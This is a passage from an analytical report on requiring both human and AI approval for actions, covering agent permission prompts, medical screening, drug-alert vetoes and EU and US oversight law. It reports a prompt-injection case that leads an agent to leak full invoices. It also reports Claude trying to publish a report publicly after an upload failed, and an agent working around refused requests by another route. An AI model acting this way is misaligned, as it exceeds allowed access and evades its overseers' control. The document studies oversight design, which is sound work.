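Fewer prompts should help if people stop reading because they see too many, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. In Yan's experiment, however, people who answered 10 prompts blocked no more overreach than people who answered 18, even though they spent about 12 seconds on each prompt and the other group spent about 8. The simulated day was too short to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about people who face hundreds of prompts.

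A better reason to cut prompts is that fewer prompts make people less likely to switch the checks off. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks altogether.

The share of prompts that involve dangerous actions also depends on which prompts are removed. If fixed rules let harmless kinds of action, such as reading a file, run without approval, dangerous ones make up a larger share of the remaining prompts. If an automated check blocks dangerous actions before the person sees them, the share falls. A developer who wants people to stay alert should therefore remove the harmless prompts first.

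Approving a plan lets the user make one decision about something they understand instead of dozens of decisions. But a plan can't cover everything an agent does when a step fails. In an incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A user would have had no reason to reject a plan to upload the report, but auto mode blocked the attempt to publish it.

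Refusing individual steps may also fail to stop the agent. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. It may work better if the user approves the plan and an automated check compares each step with it. Both would still have to agree, but neither would repeat the other's work. The high rejection rate for plans makes this promising, though Anthropic didn't plant dangerous steps in plans, so we don't know how many of them users would catch.

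### Prompts that show consequences

People may also approve bad actions because the prompt gives too little information. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor, and both the recipient and the file name look right.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four kinds of prompt on cases like this. They had 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind, decide 12 requests each, half of them unsafe:

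| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence, for example that the file was built from the full invoices, may have helped further, but the difference could be due to chance. Doing so made no difference when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the summary.

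In ordinary use, the better prompt would make people refuse more safe requests for each extra unsafe one they stop than the table suggests. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were unsafe, people who saw the consequence would stop about 31 more unsafe requests than people who saw a short description, but they would also refuse about 580 more safe ones. The increase in refusals is probably smaller in practice, because volunteers who see an unsafe request every other time have reason to be suspicious. The increase in unsafe requests stopped may be smaller too. Hossain and colleagues call for studies that vary how rare violations are, because they expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare.

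Good consequence summaries can also make the two approvals less independent. The summary comes from software that tracks where each file's contents originated. If the software misses a link, both the person and any automated check that uses the same record will miss it too. The volunteers didn't face this problem because their summaries were always correct. In a separate test, the software detected 89% of violations. When it blocked actions on its own, harmful actions by one agent fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks, while legitimate tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100.

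### Planted errors

To help screeners detect rare targets, airports use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real bags. Screeners find out straight away when they have spotted one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that many countries require the system, but that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make it less effective. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that hadn't.

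Their own experiments show that realism matters because people learn to look for what they keep finding. Students searched 150 displays for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of them. The researchers then mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a target, usually the same letter. Students found 79% of the real targets with that letter, up from 70%. They also found 70% of the real targets with the letter that was seldom planted, up from 67%, but that rise could be chance. In another experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted.

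Feedback improved accuracy, but planted targets helped even without feedback, apparently because they made targets seem more common. Planting at the same rate among approval prompts would give reviewers a lot of extra work, adding 50 fake dangerous requests to every 150 real requests.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and only bursts of frequent targets worked, but these bursts also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase, though the letters used in their experiment were hard to mistake for anything else. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

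When a human and an AI must both approve an action, the planted actions should resemble the harmful ones the AI lets through. If a developer plants only commands that delete everything, users will get better at spotting what the AI already blocks, but may be no better at noticing a payment from the wrong account. Logs of harmful actions the AI missed would be a better source.

A company could also run Anthropic's test on its own staff, planting bad actions to measure which approvers still refuse them. Even if the test didn't make anyone more careful, the company would know which approvers it could no longer count as a safeguard.

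## What an extra veto costs when not acting also does harm

Even an approver who reads every prompt will refuse some good actions, and so will an automated check. In Yan's experiment, giving the model a final veto would have stopped more than a quarter of the actions the user needed. How much this matters depends on how much harm not acting does.

### Which mistake is worse

In breast screening, the action is recalling a woman for more tests. Suppose two readers judge each mammogram independently. They catch shares *s*₁ and *s*₂ of the cancers and wrongly flag shares *f*₁ and *f*₂ of the healthy women.

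- If both must agree before a recall, they catch *s*₁*s*₂ of the cancers and recall *f*₁*f*₂ of the healthy women.
- If either may flag, they catch 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) of the cancers and recall 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) of the healthy women.

Take 10,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer, and readers who each catch 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 5% of healthy women:

| Who must flag a woman | Cancers caught | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled |
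|---|---|---|---|
| One reader working alone | 40 | 10 | about 498 |
| Both readers | 32 | 18 | about 25 |
| Either reader | 48 | 2 | about 970 |

The either-may-flag rule catches 16 more cancers than the both-must-agree rule but also recalls about 945 more healthy women, or 59 for each extra cancer. It is the better rule if missing a cancer does more harm than 59 unnecessary recalls.

Accuracy can't settle whether to require both readers to agree before recalling a woman or to let either one flag her. Requiring both gives the right answer for 99.6% of the women, compared with 90.3% if either may flag, but recalling nobody would be right for 99.5%. Campagner and colleagues note that requiring both can be more accurate than the human alone when a disease is rare, while letting either flag can be more accurate than the AI alone when it is common.

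*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* analysed 99,013 screenings, in which the first radiologist's recalls found 616 cancers and raised 2,312 false alarms. Letting a second radiologist recall women independently brought the totals to 698 cancers and 2,842 false alarms. The second reader therefore added between six and seven false alarms for each extra cancer found. This is a better ratio than in my example, probably because real radiologists wrongly flag fewer than the 5% of women I assumed and often flag the same ones.

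Readers can also discuss their disagreements instead of applying a fixed rule. In *Screening mammography*, a study of 54,808 women, one reader found cancer in 0.68% and the other in 0.63%. Their joint decisions found it in 0.78%, with no more false alarms than the more cautious reader had raised alone. Discussion can also lose cancers, as it did in the London study. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, adding a second reader and a discussion led to 37 more cancers being found, but the discussion also led the readers to dismiss one that the first had flagged.

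For an agent's actions, Li and Hai provide a formula for comparing rules. The expected loss is proportional to

(share of good actions stopped) + κ × (share of bad actions allowed)

Here κ is the odds that an action is bad, multiplied by how many times worse it is to allow a bad action than to stop a good one. Take the earlier example, in which the human catches 70% of bad actions and stops 5% of good ones, the AI catches 90% and stops 10%, and 1 action in 100 is bad. If their mistakes are independent, the best rule is:

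| How many times worse it is to allow a bad action | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Less than about 35 | Approval from either is enough |
| About 35 to 64 | The AI decides alone |
| More than about 64 | Both must approve |

Overlapping mistakes weaken the either-approval rule as well as the both-must-agree rule, because a second chance at approval then rescues fewer good actions.

### A block that doctors could barely override

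The closest thing to a clinical trial of a both-must-agree rule began in August 2006 at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, a year after they and colleagues published it. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

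The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to one of two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned any clinician who prescribed the two drugs together. In the other group, the prescribing software blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop" because it was deliberately inconvenient to get past. Clinicians had to call the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

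The software blocked 194 orders. In 57% of these cases, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which was the response the researchers wanted. In the control group, where the software silently recorded 148 orders it would have blocked, the figure was 13.5%. The block became steadily less effective after the first three months, but the groups still differed at the end.

The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial early because four patients in the blocked group had a drug they needed delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never received it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The four were among only 52 patients in that group who had set off the alert, or about one in 13. The four patients' records showed no resulting infection or clot. Before the trial,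 the same board had been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to leave the control group without it.

At the control group's rate, clinicians would have given up about 26 of the 194 orders, so the block led them to give up roughly 85 more. The researchers didn't measure how many of those patients would have bled, so we can't tell whether the block was worth four interruptions in treatment. Several alerts could concern the same patient.

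The veto in this trial came from a fixed rule, not an AI model that could take the patient's condition into account. A better check might have blocked fewer necessary prescriptions. But the rule covered one of the few drug interactions known to matter, and its blocks still delayed care. Strom told HCPLive that such blocks should be used only when no exception is acceptable, such as when a doctor prescribes the acne drug isotretinoin, which causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

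### Warnings that clinicians override

Most prescribing software only warns clinicians, who usually override the warning. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found that physicians overrode 90% of drug interaction alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, put the figure at about 80%. The share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3% in one study to over 90% in another, so the override rate is a poor measure of how careful clinicians are.

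Physicians are right to override many alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers examined 382 alerts for 20 medicines and judged only 28 of them clinically relevant. If those alerts had been vetoes, they would have needlessly blocked more than 12 prescriptions for each one worth questioning. The reviewers chose these medicines because physicians often overrode their alerts, so a typical alert may be more useful.

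An overridden warning can also do some good. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a physician may prescribe two drugs despite a warning and then order an ECG to check that the patient is safe. The software counts this as an override, but a veto would have prevented the treatment.

It is less clear that warnings help patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing, but only 11 measured what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit. Most of the studies were weak. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) considered only drug interaction alerts and relied mainly on randomised trials. Across eight studies, the alerts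 modestly changed prescribing but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent.

### A language model that warns but can't block

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, uses a warning system called AI Consult, which sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points during a visit. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red pop-up requires the clinician to acknowledge a serious concern before continuing, but not to change anything (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

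Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians rated a sample of the notes without knowing which group they came from. By their ratings, clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software recorded its warnings without showing them. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues, all without blocking anything. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

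The ratings also give a rough idea of what a veto would have done. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended with the treatment still marked red, so nearly a third of the treatments a veto would have blocked had no significant error. More than half of the diagnoses it would have blocked also had no significant error. These shares are uncertain because two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error.

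A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed 9,347 patients for 14 days to test whether they did better when their clinician had AI Consult. Treatment failed for 2.2% of those whose clinician had it and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured AI Consult, but the difference could be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

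The trial also provides the best argument for giving the tool more power. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the advice fully and 57% partly, and the panel thought their response was justified in 28% of cases. This advice was much better than the drug alerts that physicians override, so making it harder to dismiss might help. But 4% of it was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and neither study tested a version that can block an action.

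A warning, unlike a veto, can also prompt an action that nobody had proposed. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her detect signs of a heart defect in an infant. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. She says that otherwise "that child would have just gone home".

### When the human's approval pays for itself

Adding a human's approval to an automated check is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the value of the good actions it stops plus the cost of the person's time. For each action reviewed, that means

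*q* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *s* × *V* + *T*

- *q* is the share of actions that are bad.
- *c* is how much the human adds to the catch rate.
- *H* is the harm one bad action does.
- *s* is the share of good actions that only the human stops.
- *V* is the value lost when a good action doesn't go ahead.
- *T* is the cost of reviewing one action.

The first example is a programmer who approves an agent's routine commands. Suppose one command in 10,000 is harmful and the human adds 0.57 percentage points to the catch rate, as Anthropic's testers would have. One extra catch then takes about 1.75 million prompts (1 / (0.0001 × 0.0057)), or some 2,400 hours of reading at five seconds per prompt. Suppose also that an hour of the programmer's time costs $50, and that the programmer wrongly stops one good command in 1,000, losing ten minutes each time.

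In another example, an employee reviews a company's large, irreversible payments. One in 200 payments is fraudulent or mistaken. The automated check catches 90% of those, and the employee catches half of the rest, which raises the catch rate to 95%. Each review takes five minutes. The employee also wrongly refuses 2% of good payments, and each wrong refusal costs $100.

| | Routine commands | Large payments |
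|---|---|---|
| Reviews for each extra catch | 1.75 million | 4,000 |
| Hours of reviewing | about 2,440 | about 333 |
| Cost of that time | $121,800 | $16,700 |
| Cost of good actions stopped | $14,600 | $8,000 |
| Total cost of each extra catch | $136,400 | $24,700 |

If a bad action costs $50,000 in both cases, human approval is worth having for the payments but not for the commands. Reviewing a payment takes 60 times as long as reviewing a command, but bad payments are 50 times as common as harmful commands, and human review adds almost nine times as much to the catch rate for payments.

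The figures for commands are rough because the 0.57 points come from only six refusals. The plausible range for the testers' performance implies between about 0.8 million and 4.5 million prompts for each extra catch. If one command in 1,000 were harmful, the cost would fall to about $13,600, and the programmer's approval would be worthwhile too. A developer therefore needs to know both how often the agent proposes something harmful and how well people spot it.

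Whether a second approval is worthwhile for payments depends on how much a wrongful refusal costs. If a supplier holds up a delivery whenever a payment is late, and each delay costs the company $1,000, the 80 good payments refused for each extra catch would cost $80,000. That is more than the $50,000 the catch saves, even before counting the employee's time. With these figures, the second approval is not worthwhile if a wrongful refusal costs more than about $420. The company could keep the cost below that by having someone else settle each refusal within the hour.

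## What the law asks of the human who approves

Apart from stopping errors, another reason to require a person's approval is that someone has to answer for the decision. On this view, a bank should have an employee sign each loan refusal even if the employee catches nothing that the software misses.

### Someone to answer for it

A customer who is refused a loan can ask the employee for reasons, complain to a manager or sue the bank. An employer can dismiss a careless approver, and a medical board can take away a doctor's licence, but an AI model has no job, licence or savings to lose. Requiring a person to sign also settles in advance who must explain a bad decision. Without a signature, the developer, the bank and whoever supplied the data can each blame the others.

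This is a good argument for making a person responsible, but not always for having that person approve every action. A manager who sets the AI's threshold and reads its error reports can be held responsible for 10,000 decisions, and can probably explain a mistake better than a clerk who clicked "yes". The case for individual approval is strongest when someone ought to consider one person's circumstances, as when an agency withdraws a disability benefit.

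### Blame without control

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't be accountable in a way that serves justice. But she objects that the blame often falls on the nearest operator, who had little control over what went wrong. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

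One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water. No instrument showed them the water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters. Early headlines mostly blamed human error.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own emergency braking, which would probably have prevented the collision. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. The driver bore some blame, having reportedly been watching a television show on a phone. But Uber had assigned one person to monitor a car that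 mostly drove itself, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring.

An approval prompt can shift blame in the same way. If an agent asks for permission 100 times a day and the user approves a command that deletes a database, the log shows the approval but not that the developer designed a process in which few people would have noticed the danger.

Operators don't always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that investigators had months to find the software fault before the story became public. She writes about public blame, not legal liability, so courts may divide responsibility differently.

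### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is meant to give overseers some real control. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, lending and policing, and some AI in products such as medical devices. A programming agent that asks before running a command wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

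- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

A human veto fits these requirements well, but an AI veto may not. If a high-risk system blocks an action and the overseer has no way to allow it, the overseer can't reverse the system's output. The words "appropriate and proportionate" may permit such a veto, but a company would be safer with a slow override than with none.

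The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera footage to a database. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This amounts to joint approval by three parties, since the deployer can act only if the system reports a match and both people confirm it.

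Article 14 doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first one's answer. Both may know that the system has reported a match. A recital to the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. EU or national law can also waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A false match can do great harm in these areas, as the wrongful arrest in Detroit showed.

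### The new dates

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, that postponed it:

| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, lending and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Lawmakers changed it partly because of delays in preparing the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply.

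Systems already in use when the rules start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep an unchanged lending system for years without having to meet Article 14.

### Is awareness enough?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act requires awareness of automation bias when much of the cause lies in the system's design and the conditions of use. Article 14 gives the duty to enable awareness only to the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions, even though the deployer controls the workload, the training and the time people have. The provider may treat this duty as a duty to print a warning.

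Skitka's and Lyell's experiments support this criticism, since the students who took part missed errors despite knowing that the software could be wrong. A warning is unlikely to help much when an approver has 20 seconds per case.

Laux and Ruschemeier answer their own criticism with a stricter reading of Article 14. They argue that a warning that changes nothing shouldn't satisfy the article, because it requires people to be able to oversee the system *effectively*. They also think deployers should have to raise awareness to the extent that they control the causes of the bias. Courts may read the article differently once it applies.

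Even on the strict reading, a breach would be hard to prove. One wrong approval doesn't show automation bias, since people also make mistakes without AI. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look for signs of inattention in the timing of people's decisions.

It may also be unclear whether the approver was wrong. In one example, the provider of a hiring system promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the promised level, but picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer could reasonably call this unfair or attribute it to the small numbers.

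They propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. Testing each oversight arrangement would give the best evidence, though they doubt that lawmakers will demand anything so expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. Only an experiment can show whether people press an override button when they should, since a checklist can confirm only that the button exists.

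### When a signature counts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent.

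Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the software decides. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Laux and Ruschemeier still find the required level of involvement unclear, and think an outsider could almost never prove that a human really made a decision.

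In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use. As Laux and Ruschemeier describe the ruling, a decision counts as automated if it rested decisively on the automated score, even if an employee had the power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

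The ruling creates a problem for requiring both approvals. Suppose a bank lends only if an AI and a loan officer both approve. A human approves every loan, but when the AI refuses, the application fails even if the officer would approve it. That refusal looks like an automated decision, and it hurts the applicant. Unless an exception applies, the bank would need to let a person overturn the AI's refusals, so the AI would no longer have a veto.

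The EU is also revising the GDPR. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, found that an early draft by member states appeared to drop a proposed rewrite of Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the member states had agreed on their position in October, but that it still had to go into negotiations. The existing article applies until those negotiations end.

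### Denying care in seconds

Some American states regulate the human's role more directly. Under a California law in force since January 2025, a health insurer's AI may approve care on its own but may not deny, delay or change it on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional can do that, after considering the patient's case. A similar Arizona law, which took effect in July 2026, requires the insurer's medical director to review each such denial and use independent medical judgement.

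If the insurer uses AI to screen requests, these laws require both the AI and a clinician to agree before the insurer can deny care, but the AI's approval is enough for the patient to get it. This adds a check on denials, which can harm the patient, and keeps easy approvals fast. It doesn't protect against the AI approving unsuitable care, but the patient's own doctor has already recommended the treatment.

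The clinician's review is the weak point. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm had flagged the claims, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna replied that the system checked claims only after patients had received treatment, so it didn't deny anyone care.

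At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take about 100 hours to review, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes each. Review time is better evidence of rubber-stamping than a high rate of agreement would be, because careful doctors would often agree with an accurate algorithm, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. The average could include a few careful reviews, but not many. The insurer also saves money when its doctors agree to a denial, so it has little reason to slow them down. Regulators could check review times, though a minimum time wouldn't ensure that doctors read the files.

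### Oversight in practice

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a Polish program for jobseekers in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The program sorted jobseekers into three groups to decide how much help they got. Employment advisers had formal authority to overrule it, as the AI Act will require, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

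The paper also reports a study of hiring and lending by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,400 professionals. In its experiments, some people saw recommendations from an AI, either one designed to reduce bias or one that wasn't, and others saw none. People were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

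A second approval adds protection only if people reject bad recommendations more often than good ones, and here they didn't. One reason may be that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. An approver who sees one rejected woman can't tell that the system rejects women too often, so someone has to examine the totals. The result is stronger evidence against using case-by-case approval to prevent discrimination than against using it to stop an obviously wrong payment.

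The EDPS also cites the Eticas Foundation's 2022 audit of VioGén, an algorithm that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. The auditors found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, so the algorithm's designers had far more influence over the outcomes than the officers did.

The figure limits how many of VioGén's errors the officers could have corrected, though, like the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, it can't show whether they were careless. If VioGén were wrong in 3% of cases, officers who overruled it in 5% could have caught every mistake. If it were wrong in 20%, they would have left at least 15% of all cases wrong, however carefully they worked.

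The police could have officers record their assessments before seeing the algorithm's, then compare both with what happened later. This test would be imperfect because police protection may prevent violence that an assessment correctly predicted.
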